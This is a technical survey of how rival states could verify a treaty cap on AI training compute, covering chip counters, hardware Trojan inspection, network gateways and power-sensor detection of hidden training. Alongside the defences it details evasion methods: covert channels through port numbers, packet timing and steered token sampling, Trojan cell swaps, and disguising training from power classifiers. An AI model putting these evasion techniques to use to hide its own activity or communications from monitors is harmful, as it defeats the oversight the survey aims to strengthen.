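Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip keeps one running total, B reports 3,000 and A adds this to its own 2,000, giving 5,000 when the true total is 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate count for every chip. Whenever a chip sends data, it also sends its list of counts, and the recipient keeps the higher figure for each chip. A list covering a million sources would take only about 30 megabytes. The final certificate can then show how much work might have contributed to the model.

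The Prover could still try to break the link between two parts of a run by saving a half-trained model, erasing the count and reloading the model as ordinary data. The states could require an auditor to examine incoming data, or delay large files before they enter the cluster. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP through restarts would take at least 30 months. Honest developers would also have to wait, unless an auditor cleared their data.

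The method can also overcount. If one model generates training data for another, the total may include the compute used by both, although the illustrative treaty would count only the second model's training. The states would have to use the detailed list to subtract the first model's compute, or accept a stricter limit than they had agreed to.

A detailed list of the devices' records reveals how the developer organised the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the devices instead combine their records into a statement that the model used less than a certain number of FLOP, so the rival would not see the exact total. Because the guarantee processor is programmable, the states could change that number later.

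### Limits on links between chips

Restricting communication between chips could make a precise count less important. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips whose links to the outside can carry text but are too slow for training updates. They consider this design especially promising because inspectors would not need to see the developer's code. They expect small changes to existing technology to be enough, provided inspectors can visit and monitor the chips.

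Encryption is one way to enforce the restriction. Before a job starts, the Prover declares which chips will communicate, and the guarantee processors give decryption keys only to approved partners. Other chips would receive data they could not read. Petrie and Aarne's version uses one key for everything a chip sends, so breaking into one recipient would expose all traffic from every chip that sends to it.

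One such group would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a faster run has to combine several. Suppose the Prover links 78 groups, or about 10,000 chips, to train the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier. Each training step processes four million tokens and takes about 0.6 seconds of calculation. At 16 bits per parameter, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes.

The table assumes that calculation stops while each group sends its updates. It ignores the time needed to combine them.

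| Speed of the outside link | Time to send the updates | Run with an exchange after every step | Run with an exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s for each chip | 1.6 seconds | 106 days | 30 days |
| 1 GB/s for each group | 200 seconds | 27 years | 49 days |
| 1 MB/s for each group | 2.3 days | 27,000 years | 54 years |

The effect of a bandwidth limit therefore depends on whether it applies to each chip or to a whole group of chips. Ansari describes a proposal to restrict communication outside an approved group to less than 1 GB/s. If that limit applied to each chip, the forbidden run would still finish within four months. If the whole group had to share 1 GB/s, the run would be impractical with conventional training but feasible for a developer that could exchange updates less often.

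Text inference needs much less bandwidth. A group of chips producing 100,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would send only 0.4 MB/s. A 1 MB/s limit would allow this, but it would be too slow for services that produce a lot of video, and loading a new model of about 200 GB would take 2.3 days.

New training methods weaken the limit by letting chips communicate less often and send less data. The last column assumes that a model still learns well with 500 steps between exchanges, which may not be true for a model this large. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, but the model in this example is ten times larger. If developers also compressed the updates a hundredfold, even the run limited to 1 MB/s would take only about seven months.

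Better algorithms create a second problem, because they reduce the need to link groups. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then by the third year a single group of 128 chips could train a model that matches today's forbidden model in under three months. The states would have to reduce the size of the groups as well as the speed of the links between them. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what link speed would block frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing, so any figure in a treaty would need testing first.

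### What current chips already offer

NVIDIA's H100 has several of the necessary parts. According to Ansari, it has keys fused into the chip during manufacture, secure boot, remote attestation and the performance counters. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described NVIDIA's confidential computing as an early-access feature that worked within one server but not across several. The 10,000-chip job would need it to work across more than a thousand servers, assuming eight chips in each.

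Baker and colleagues list Google and Huawei among the companies that have introduced or announced forms of confidential computing for AI chips. AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the systems broken in 2025, mainly protects and attests to work on the server's main processor, so it is less useful for showing what an accelerator did. The UK AI Security Institute has already used some implementations of confidential computing in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

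Chip features also change between generations, so before relying on any chip sold in 2026, the states would need to check the maker's current specifications for that model, especially whether its protection covers a whole cluster. They would also need features that ordinary customers have little reason to request. Ansari finds no existing chip feature that enforces a treaty-style limit on links, and cites an assessment that on-chip metering has no working prototype.

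Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to hold against a determined state. Their evidence includes an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Security researchers told them that hardware companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. They also note that NVIDIA offered no general reward for reporting flaws, and that its GPUs lacked a separate region used only for security.

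Some evidence is encouraging. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on some of NVIDIA's small internal processors appears to have mathematical proofs of correctness. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that iPhones are much harder to break into than they were a decade ago, and that existing AI chips might prove secure enough. But a proof about one program does not cover the whole chip, and the Prover has prolonged physical access to the hardware, which a phone thief would rarely have.

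Commercial incentives make chip security difficult to improve. Extra security can slow a chip down or delay its release, and the accelerator has to serve paying customers as well as the Verifier. Updates can fix some flaws in system software, but they usually cannot fix flaws in the circuits. If a circuit flaw made the accelerators in the illustrative case unusable for verification, each state would have to spend about $30 billion to replace its million chips at $30,000 each.

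Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. A treaty signed before then would have to rely mainly on equipment added to existing servers and on inspectors.

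## Checking chips that the inspected state made itself

The signature on a workload certificate proves little if the Prover's own companies designed the chip, manufactured it and created its key. The maker could keep a copy of the key. It could also extract the key before the chip's protections are active or issue false certificates, according to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*. Even without misusing the key, the maker could build in a hardware Trojan that makes the operation counter report half the true number.

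Most research on Trojans assumes that an honest designer sends a design to a factory abroad, which might tamper with it. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, explicitly excludes the case of an untrusted design owner. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, comes closer to that case by proposing a way to rate threats when participants at several stages of production collude. Between rival states, participants at every stage may collude, so the Verifier has to start by checking the design.

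### From the design to the layout

Engineers first describe a chip in code. Software turns the code into a list of logic gates and their connections, then into a *layout*, which gives the position of every transistor and wire. Sisejkovic and colleagues point out that designers also buy circuit blocks from other companies and add test circuits that expose the chip's internal state. The Prover would have to disclose all of this, because a test circuit that lets a factory read internal values might also let someone read a key.

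Reviewers then look for functions with no declared purpose. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to review the part of an open-source Nvidia accelerator design that passes configuration requests to the rest of the chip. In simulation, 30 of the 31 requests sent to this part reached other components without any check on whether the sender had permission. The other went to an unused address.

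The surrounding circuitry may do the checking, so Hasan and colleagues don't claim that this makes real chips vulnerable. Rival states would still find the result hard to interpret, because a missing check could be a backdoor, an oversight or a sensible decision, and the code would look the same in each case. They would do better to agree that any such gap must be closed than to argue about why it was there.

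Testing the finished chip can't replace this review. If a hidden function activates only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Factory tests miss even some accidental faults. According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), the number of defective data-centre chips that pass them is at least ten times the industry's target.

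Next, the Verifier checks that the approved code produces the declared layout, either with software that compares the two or by running the design tools again. The tools typically come from Cadence or Synopsys, both American, so a Chinese Verifier would want to check them too. Working backwards from a photographed chip to its code is harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem, so the practical route is to compare the code with the layout first, and then the layout with the chip.

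The layout can be built from compromised parts. It consists largely of *standard cells*, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. Researchers at the University of Arizona (2025) warn that someone could hide Trojans in the cell library, which designers usually trust. Every copy of a compromised cell on the chip would then match the reference, so reviewers have to inspect the library as well.

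### Choosing which chips to destroy

Detailed imaging usually destroys a chip, so the Verifier can examine only a sample. If the Prover put a Trojan in every chip, opening one would be enough, provided the imaging can detect it. If the Prover altered only 800 of a million chips, the Verifier would need to sample 3,743, by the formula given earlier, for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. Destroying that many accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $112 million. If 10,000 were altered, the Verifier would need only 299, costing about $9 million.

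The chips to inspect have to be chosen after manufacture, or the Prover could make a few unaltered chips for the inspectors. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, suggests publicly registering every chip in a batch and then shuffling them with a public source of random numbers. It also suggests adding some deliberately altered chips, with a sealed record of which they are. This would help rivals by showing whether the inspectors can find a real change.

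Two problems are still unsolved. A half-dismantled chip can no longer sign anything, so it is hard to prove which chip it was. An inspector might also falsely claim to have found a Trojan. As a partial solution, the chip could sign a fresh random number just before technicians open it. Both states would be present from then on, and each would keep its own copy of the images. If they disputed a finding, they could examine a second chip from the same batch, although this would not help if the Prover had altered only the first one.

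### What electron microscopes can find

To examine a chip, technicians grind or etch away its layers and photograph them with a scanning electron microscope. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes the main public test of this method, a 2023 experiment by Endres Puschner and colleagues. The team had four chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), and their design files. They couldn't plant Trojans in finished chips, so one of them altered the design files. The others then searched for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were.

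They found 37 of the 40 changes across the four chips. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The experiment also produced 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in every 3,000.

It was still unclear whether better microscopes would solve the problem, so Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They note that most of the false alarms and all of the misses came from the 28 nm chip. To compare chip generations, they looked at the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. They combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise, then lined up pairs of cells with different functions and calculated the share of vias that matched. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

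| Manufacturing generation | Planted changes missed in 2023 | Average similarity of cell pairs | Pairs with identical vias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 0.50 | 5 |

The improved method found all the planted changes, including the three that the first team had missed. But a cheating state would choose the changes that are hardest to see. Many of the pairs of cells that look most alike are logical opposites, such as one that passes a signal on and one that reverses it, so swapping one for the other can turn "access denied" into "access granted".

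Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated this on the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping three cells in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. On an accelerator, a Trojan like this could let unapproved software get past secure boot. They did not manufacture the altered processors. Their Trojan is also easy to notice, because anyone who tries a forbidden operation will see it succeed. Hiding it behind a secret trigger would take many more swaps, which would give inspectors more to find.

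Designers can defend against such swaps by avoiding the look-alike cells, which are known. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on chip area or speed, and the Verifier can confirm from the disclosed layout that the cells are absent. Avoiding them stops a saboteur who can only exchange standard cells, but a colluding manufacturer can do much more. Dorschel and colleagues accept that no practical defence exists against an attacker with essentially no restrictions.

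### Changes too small or too analogue to see

A manufacturer can alter a transistor without changing its shape. Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. Changing the dopants can alter what a circuit does while leaving an ordinary microscope image almost unchanged. Some imaging methods do reveal dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting good images of this kind for an entire chip would be costly and difficult.

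Another type of Trojan, A2, uses analogue electronics. It collects a little electric charge each time a nearby wire switches, and changes a stored value when it has collected enough. Tests are unlikely to trigger it unless they switch that wire often enough. The circuit is visible in principle, but it can be as small as a single logic gate. *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing protective wires around the most sensitive ones, so that nobody can attach an A2 circuit without visibly disturbing the protective wires. This suits a suspicious Verifier, because it can check a few protected wires more thoroughly than the rest of the chip.

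### One security block against a whole accelerator

An H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 814 square millimetres of silicon. At that density, one of the security blocks Petrie proposes, with up to 40,000 transistors, would occupy roughly 400 square micrometres, which is a square about a fifth as wide as a human hair.

The imaging times are rough estimates that assume a microscope records points 5 nm apart, spends a microsecond on each and photographs 20 layers. These settings are illustrative, and the estimates leave out the time needed to prepare the chip, refocus and retake bad images.

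| Area | Share of the chip | Time with one beam |
|---|---|---|
| One security block | 0.00005% | 5 minutes |
| All 10,000 blocks | 0.5% | 38 days |
| Whole chip | 100% | 21 years |

A microscope with 100 beams could photograph the whole chip in about 75 days. If a standard cell has ten transistors on average, the chip has about 8 billion cells, and checking them at the 2023 experiment's false-alarm rate would produce 2.7 million false alarms. One person reviewing one alarm a minute would need about 25 years. A single block would produce only one or two false alarms. These figures somewhat overstate the work for a whole chip, because much of an accelerator is repetitive memory that software can check more easily.

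The Verifier could therefore examine a few chips completely and a large sample in part. Imaging one block on each of 3,743 chips would take only 14 days of microscope time. An attacker has to disable most of the blocks in Petrie's design, and even if only half the blocks on a chip had been altered, three chosen at random would include an altered one 88% of the time. The Verifier would still need to examine some chips completely, because the Prover might leave every block intact and add wiring that bypasses them.

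X-ray imaging could allow inspectors to examine chips without destroying them. USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019) describes a method that directs X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, at a small region of a rotating chip. Swiss and American researchers have since reached a record resolution of 4 nm in three dimensions, according to USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits*. That is fine enough to show much of a modern chip's wiring.

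An image of a whole accelerator at that resolution would be far larger. If the circuitry is 10 micrometres deep, an H100 contains about 10^17 cubes measuring 4 nm on each side. At one byte per cube, the image would take up 127 petabytes, compared with 64 gigabytes for a security block. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray methods so far either need a synchrotron or have limited resolution. Synchrotrons are scarce and belong to governments or research institutes, so the states would also have to agree on whose machine to use.

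Infrared imaging is much faster but shows less detail. The *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* describe an automated system that photographs whole chips through the silicon in minutes, showing details down to about a micrometre. It can't distinguish individual transistors, but it might show that a large block is missing or in the wrong place. At five minutes per chip, ten machines could scan a million chips in a year, provided the packaging leaves the back of the silicon exposed.

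### Replacing keys the maker may have copied

Inspecting the chips under a microscope can't show whether the manufacturer has kept a copy of their secret keys, even if every circuit matches the layout. A physical unclonable function doesn't remove this risk, because the manufacturer could record each chip's response before delivery.

The states therefore need to replace the keys after the chips leave the factory. If the chip generates its own key, a rigged random-number generator could make that key predictable to the maker. If the Verifier supplies the key, the Verifier could forge evidence of a violation. Each state could instead install its own secret key, and an attestation would count only if it were signed with both keys. Neither state could then forge an attestation without extracting the other's key.

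The H100's keys are fused into the chip during manufacture, so a future accelerator would need protected space for replacement keys. The Verifier's register would also have to reject the old keys. A Trojan in the key store could pass the new key to the Prover, so the states should replace keys only after the sampled chips have passed inspection. Even then, the Verifier is relying on the unopened chips being the same as the opened ones.

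### False speeds and swapped dies

A Prover that makes its own accelerators can also lie about how fast they are. If it declares a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s when the real figure is 1.5 × 10^15, ten thousand chips running at 40% of their true peak would reach the training limit in 19 days instead of the 29 days implied by the declared speed. A million such chips could appear fully occupied with declared work and still perform another 6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for more than 600 forbidden runs.

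Running test programs on a few chips gives only a minimum speed, because a hidden fast mode could stay off during the test. The chip's layout helps establish a maximum. If it shows 500,000 units that can each do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, and the circuits can run at 1.5 billion cycles a second, the chip's peak is 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The Prover might reply that a third of the units are disabled, which is plausible because manufacturers often switch off faulty parts. The Verifier would then need to know whether software could turn them back on.

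The clock speed is harder to establish because it depends partly on voltage and cooling, which the data-centre operator controls. The Verifier would therefore have to test sample chips under better cooling than the declared servers have. Otherwise, the treaty should count the chips at the highest speed their circuits could plausibly sustain.

An accelerator's package may also contain several pieces of silicon, called dies, including separate memory. The Prover could let inspectors approve one die and then seal a different one inside, or add an undeclared one. Inspectors should therefore take their samples from finished packages instead of loose dies. They could use ordinary X-rays to count the dies in many more packages, because counting dies needs far less resolution than photographing transistors. A substitute of the same size would still pass a count, so inspectors would still have to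 open some packages.

### Does any single check suffice?

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the available countermeasures in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and concluded that none gives enough protection by itself. The evidence above supports that conclusion, since each deception can get past the check best suited to finding it.

| Deception | Best check | How it could still succeed |
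|---|---|---|
| Hidden function in the code | Design review | It looks like an ordinary mistake |
| Swapped standard cell | Electron microscope | The two cells look identical |
| Changed dopants | Dopant-sensitive imaging | Covering a whole chip costs too much |
| A2 Trojan | Detailed comparison with the layout | It is one tiny circuit among billions |
| Copied key | Key replacement | A Trojan leaks the new key |
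| Swapped die | Opening finished packages | The altered package is not in the sample |
| Understated speed | Counting arithmetic units | The chip runs faster than declared |

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. Layers help only if they have different weaknesses, because a capable manufacturer would look for a change that every layer misses. A test for swapped dies, for example, would not detect changed dopants. Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan outside research. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary commerce, but few buyers photograph their chips, so Trojans could go unnoticed, and a treaty would give a state a new motive to insert them.

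The proposal also includes neutral verification bodies, which two rivals who trust no neutral party would not accept. Stricter checks for critical parts would be more useful to them. Because imaging is expensive, it makes sense to put as much of the evidence as possible in small, simple circuits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) goes further, citing Ilhan and colleagues' survey as a reason to design monitoring equipment that doesn't require both states to trust the same processor.

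### What disclosure gives away

Fully disclosing an accelerator's design would let a rival copy years of engineering work or search the design for flaws, and any flaw might also affect military systems that use related circuits. For American companies, sharing the design with a Chinese Verifier would also conflict with the purpose of US export controls.

The Prover could disclose less by, for example, dividing the layout into a million squares, giving the Verifier a hash of each, and revealing only 1,000 squares that the Verifier picks at random. The hashes would prevent the Prover from changing a square after the Verifier picks it. Because the Verifier would see only 0.1% of the design, it would have only a 0.1% chance of finding a Trojan confined to one square.

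Inspectors are much more likely to catch cheating that requires many changes. With 5,000 altered security blocks spread over the chip, about one square in 200 would contain one, and checking 1,000 squares would reveal at least one 99% of the time. Petrie's design could therefore let inspectors image less of the chip and see less of its secret design, at least when looking for attacks on the blocks themselves. The blocks' design could be fully public, since their security is supposed to depend on the keys.

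### Chinese accelerators and American ones

China's leading accelerators are Huawei's Ascend series. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them on a process usually described as 7 nm class, several generations beyond the 28 nm chip that Puschner's team had trouble with. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also design accelerators. In late 2025, Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026, though actual output may have been quite different. If the target was met, 800 accelerators would be 0.13% of one year's production of a single model, so even a small error in factory records could matter.

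How well imaging would work on these chips is uncertain. Smaller features are harder to photograph, but results from older chips don't get steadily worse as features shrink. The 40 nm library had the fewest highly similar cells, fewer even than the 90 nm one, so the choice of cells matters as well as their size. An American Verifier would need SMIC's cell library to know which cells look alike.

Inspectors might need more than one reference layout for the same product. Teardowns of Huawei accelerators in 2024 and 2025 found dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. Two chips with the same product name can therefore come from different factories and differ physically even if neither contains a Trojan. The register would have to record which factory made each die. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would still have to find chips from any secret factory, because the register would not reveal them.

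China has the same reasons to distrust American accelerators. Nvidia designs them and TSMC makes most of them, so no Chinese company controls any of the main steps. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors.

If Nvidia refused to disclose its designs, a Chinese Verifier would have to treat the chip as a closed box. For this kind of problem, *COVERT* (2026) proposes looking for Trojans in purchased commercial hardware by using statistical methods to activate events inside it. Such tests could add evidence, but they can't cover every possible trigger.

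China could also buy accelerators anonymously on the open market and compare them with those in American data centres. A physical difference might expose a version made specially for the treaty. The comparison would miss a Trojan that Nvidia had put in every chip. US export controls also make the comparison harder, because China can't legally buy the newest models that its inspectors would need to take apart.

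## Monitoring devices outside the chip

Workload certificates come from the accelerator itself, and the Prover may have designed it, built it or altered it in a laboratory. Separate devices can instead observe the accelerator without modifying it. A *network tap* copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable. A physical sensor measures unavoidable effects of a chip's operation, such as power draw, heat or electromagnetic emissions. Neither depends on the chip's signature, so stealing the chip's key doesn't help the Prover falsify their readings.

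Monitoring devices outside the chip can be designed purely for security, since they don't have to train models quickly. Baker and colleagues think this avoids the worst hardware problems of on-chip monitoring. But a dedicated device can still be insecure. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student with a laptop who broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020.

### Where a network tap can sit

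A tap closer to the chip reveals more about its work, but it has to handle more data and is harder to install.

| Position | What passes through it | Rough speed | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre boundary | User requests, answers, datasets and finished models | 12.5 GB/s per link | A device on every outside cable |
| Between servers or racks | Updates that servers exchange while training together | 100 GB/s | Network cards or switches |
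| Between chips, or between a chip and its memory | Nearly everything the chip works on | 1 TB/s or more | The accelerator's package or its maker's own links |

The innermost position needs redesigned hardware because there is no ordinary cable to tap. An accelerator's memory is sealed in the same package as the processor, and Nvidia's fast links between chips use a proprietary design. The Verifier would need the manufacturer to build in the tap, which brings back much of the problem of trusting the manufacturer.

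Taps between servers may be enough to verify the illustrative limit of 10^25 FLOP. Eight H100s in one server would need about 100 years to complete a run that large, so any practical run has to send updates between servers. But this margin is shrinking. A rack of 72 newer chips with fast internal links could finish the same run in about five years, or in under two if better algorithms cut the required compute threefold.

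Capturing the traffic is easier than interpreting it. At 100 GB/s, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it has to keep random samples or process the data immediately. The Verifier must then work out whether the samples could have come from the declared program alone. It could predict the traffic from the declared code, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also suggest a cruder check, in which the tap fills most of a cluster's memory with random data and then requests it back. If the cluster returns the data, it had little memory left for a hidden model at that moment.

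### A gateway built from devices that watch each other

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a tap, called a Secure Gateway Device, for the data-centre boundary. It would sit just inside the building, after the equipment that removes the encryption used on the public internet. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the monitored cables.

Copying the traffic would not achieve this, because data packets can carry hidden signals. When a customer's computer contacts a data centre, for example, it chooses a port number for the connection. Choosing 5000 or 5001 could stand for a 0 or a 1, and a thousand requests per second would then carry over 10 MB a day. The Prover could also hide a message in the gaps between packets. The gateway therefore handles traffic in several steps:

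1. *Agreeing on random numbers.* Each state's device picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal both and combine them. The result is unpredictable as long as either state picked at random.
2. *Cleaning the packets.* The gateway overwrites port numbers and other free choices with the agreed random numbers, and fills unused space with zeros. It keeps a table of the original ports so that replies still reach the right customer.
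3. *Fixing the timing.* It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. *Fingerprinting the contents.* It hashes what the packets contain and sends the Verifier only the hashes.
5. *Answering challenges.* Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. The Prover must send the matching data to a facility that both sides secure, where computers rerun the work without showing it to the Verifier.

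If the Prover had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one false record.

The design relies on *passive optical splitters* rather than a processor that both states trust. These glass components send part of the light in a fibre down another fibre. A splitter has no software to corrupt, and a one-way component stops whoever is watching from sending light back. On the fibre that carries hashes to the Verifier, a splitter gives the Prover a copy, so the Prover can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The Prover also controls the timing of the hashes, in case the Verifier's equipment has hidden a message in it. Another splitter lets the Verifier check that the Prover has not altered the hashes. Both states can watch the cleaned traffic to check that the gateway used the agreed random numbers.

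Hashes can still reveal short messages. If each packet contains one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the Verifier could hash every possible token in advance and look up each one the model produces. Cankaya and colleagues propose preventing this by putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together.

### What the gateway costs and assumes

The Prover has to store everything it might be challenged on. For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 1,260 petabytes a year, which would need about €22.5 million of hard drives. The Verifier's hashes would take up another 200 petabytes. The estimates are deliberately high because they assume that every token travels in its own 200-byte message. In the illustrative case, the drives for a million accelerators would cost about €225 million for each year of records, or under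 1% of the price of the chips.

A demonstration device is expected to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. So far the device exists only as a software simulation, which handled 39 million bits per second, while a typical outside link carries about 2,500 times as much. Similar devices already clean or record traffic at full speed in financial and military networks, so the speed is probably achievable, but nobody has shown that the whole design can withstand a hostile state's attempts to defeat it.

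The largest assumption is that data can leave the site only through the monitored cables. Inspectors would have to rule out hidden radio transmitters, signals sent along power lines, and drives carried out in people's pockets. The estimates also assume that the site mainly answers requests from outside users. A site that only trains models might send out one large file after several weeks. A hash of that file would establish which model left the site, but not how much computing went into it.

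### What still gets out, and what the gateway cannot stop

The largest remaining leak is in the model's own answers. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the Prover could steer the choices to spell out a hidden message. The Verifier can detect most of this by rerunning the answers, but small rounding differences between runs leave about 0.1 bits per token that it can't check. For 200,000 GPUs answering requests at full capacity, this amounts to 40 million bits per second, enough to leak the 200 GB model from the earlier example in 11 hours. These figures assume the worst case, in which the Prover controls every answer. Software that makes reruns match exactly could nearly eliminate the leak.

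The Prover could also fake hardware failures and send a message by choosing when answers break off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that at normal failure rates the same GPUs could leak about 1,000 bits a day this way. At that rate, a 200 GB model would take millions of years to leak, but 1,000 bits is enough for a sentence of text. That could be enough if a forbidden model spent a month on a weapons problem inside the building and the Prover needed to send out only the answer.

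The gateway doesn't prevent the run itself, which the illustrative treaty forbids even if the model never leaves the site. A Prover could finish the run, keep the model on site, and remove it on the day the Prover abandons the treaty. To detect the run in progress, the Verifier needs taps further inside the network or sensors on the power supply.

### Turning a power reading into operations

An accelerator that draws 700 watts while doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s would do about 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 4.9 gigawatt-hours. If 10,000 of these chips did the run, a meter on them would show 7 megawatts for 29 days.

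Working backwards from metered energy to compute is much less certain, because FLOP per joule depends on the workload. Chips use power to move data as well as to calculate, and even idle circuits leak some. Lower-precision arithmetic takes less energy per operation. Raising the clock speed increases power faster than it increases output. Training software often repeats calculations to avoid storing the results, which uses energy without adding to the training compute that the treaty counts.

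Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a form of compute accounting that uses the meter only to measure how long the chips were active. The Verifier compares this with how long the declared jobs should have taken if the Prover ran them efficiently. The result depends heavily on the efficiency the Verifier assumes. If it assumes 40% of peak speed and the Prover secretly reaches 45%, the declared work takes 11% less time than the Verifier calculates. With a million chips, the Prover could use the spare time to complete the forbidden run in under three days. If the Verifier instead assumes 45% and an honest Prover reaches only 40%, 11% of the Prover's chip time looks suspicious, far more than the 0.08% the illustrative treaty can tolerate.

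Measuring heat provides a check on the power meter. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre becomes heat, so a cooling system that removes much more heat than the metered electricity could produce suggests a hidden power cable or generator. Heat changes too slowly to reveal much about the computation itself. Ansari notes that infrared images might also help find undeclared data centres.

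### Recognising training by its pattern

The Verifier can also look at how the chips' power use varies over time. During training, a group of chips calculates at high power, exchanges updates at lower power, and repeats this about once a second. Answering users' requests produces a less regular pattern.

The 95% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from cooperative data centres. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Several studies later that year did, and they also tested evasion.

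*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) applied a classifier to the chips' own readings and identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU. Accuracy averaged 92% to 95% against disguises new to the classifier, but fell to 43% in the hardest case. A hostile Prover might not need a disguise, because its own software reports these readings and could replay old ones.

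A sensor outside the chip can identify the type of work the chip is doing from its power use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 in a test facility run by Amodo Design. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways, such as slowing it down or mixing it with inference, and tested each disguise on a classifier that had seen the other three but not that one. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, which changes a small part of the model and mixes the training with inference. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in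 power when the model's parameters change raised this to at least 98%.

The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A Prover with spare chips could make up for this by using up to 33,000 chips instead of 10,000, though inspectors would then have a larger run to find. The test covered only one GPU and fairly small models, and a state would have time to develop better disguises.

The detector in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) learns what declared, permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so it doesn't need to predict how the Prover might disguise prohibited work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the samples of prohibited training, including training hidden in five different ways. Incomplete or corrupt recordings of the permitted work can undermine the detector, and the Prover has a motive to corrupt them. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving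 inspectors temporary access to the code so that they know what each recording contains.

These tests treat all training as prohibited. The illustrative treaty allows any number of runs below 10^25 FLOP, so the Verifier also has to know which chips are training together. Chips in the same run usually synchronize at every step, so matching timing patterns in different racks might show that the racks are part of one run, but none of the tests checked this.

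### Can sensors find 1% of the chips?

The 10,000 chips in a 29-day forbidden run would account for about 1% of the fleet's power. A single power reading for the whole fleet would be nearly useless for finding them, because time of day alone changed the chips' throughput by 1% to 2% when Meta trained Llama 3. Whether power meters can detect the run therefore depends on how many the Verifier has and how thinly the Prover spreads the run.

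| One meter for each | Meters needed | Run's share of a reading if its chips are together | If spread as thinly as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Site with 10,000 chips | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| Server with eight chips | 125,000 | 100% | 12.5% |
| Chip | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The best evidence for site meters is a simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). It modelled a meter on a whole data centre and a detector that tracks the rhythm of training as it drifts. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the detector found at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

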